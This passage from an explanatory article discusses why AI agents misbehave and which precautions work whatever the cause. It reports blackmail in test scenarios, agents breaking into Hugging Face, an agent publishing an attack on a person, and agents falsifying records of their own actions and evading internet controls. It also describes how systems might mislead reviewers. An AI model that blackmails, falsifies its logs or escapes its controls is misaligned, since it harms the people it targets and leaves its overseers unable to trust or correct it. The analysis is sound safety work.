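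Sydney and the Hugging Face break-in together suggest that hostile language is a poor guide to dangerous behaviour. Bing Chat wrote about stealing nuclear codes but stole nothing, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote mostly about passing a test.

### Precautions that depend on the explanation

Some precautions work only if the trouble comes from a character or a prompt, and others work whatever the cause.

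| Precaution | If a character or an instruction is the cause | If the model has a goal of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of well-behaved AI | Makes a hostile character less likely | May change the model's manner and leave the goal |
| Rewriting the system prompt | Removes the cue | May hide the goal until another prompt lets it show |
| Checking activations for traits such as malice | Can give early warning | May miss an aim that involves no malice |
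| Requiring a person's approval before the system posts or sends anything | Stops the harmful message | Stops it too, unless the system misleads the reviewer |
| Limiting the accounts and networks it can reach | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, though the system may look for a way out |

There is good evidence that training the character can help. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented stories about AIs behaving well, and the models then misbehaved less in the tests, even though none of the stories were written to resemble the blackmail scenario. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant declining similar temptations did surprisingly little, lowering Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

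A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. Since these conversations looked nothing like the tests, the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

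A model also doesn't necessarily become the character it learns about. Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. If Anthropic's account of the blackmail is right, the difference means that some other character could take over.

Operators can require approval for an agent's actions and limit its access without settling these questions. If the operator of MJ Rathbun had insisted on reading each post before publication, the attack on Shambaugh could have appeared only with the operator's consent. Shambaugh says that the exact degree of autonomy interests researchers but changes little for the people such agents may target. As a precaution, the operator ran the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal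 data but not Shambaugh.

Monitoring is also useful whatever the explanation, but someone has to be able to see everything an agent does. MJ Rathbun's operator spread the work across several companies' models so that no one company could see all of it. At OpenAI, the agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, with limited success, and got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet. A developer can restrict and monitor a system without knowing why it misbehaves, as long as the system can't alter the restrictions or the records.
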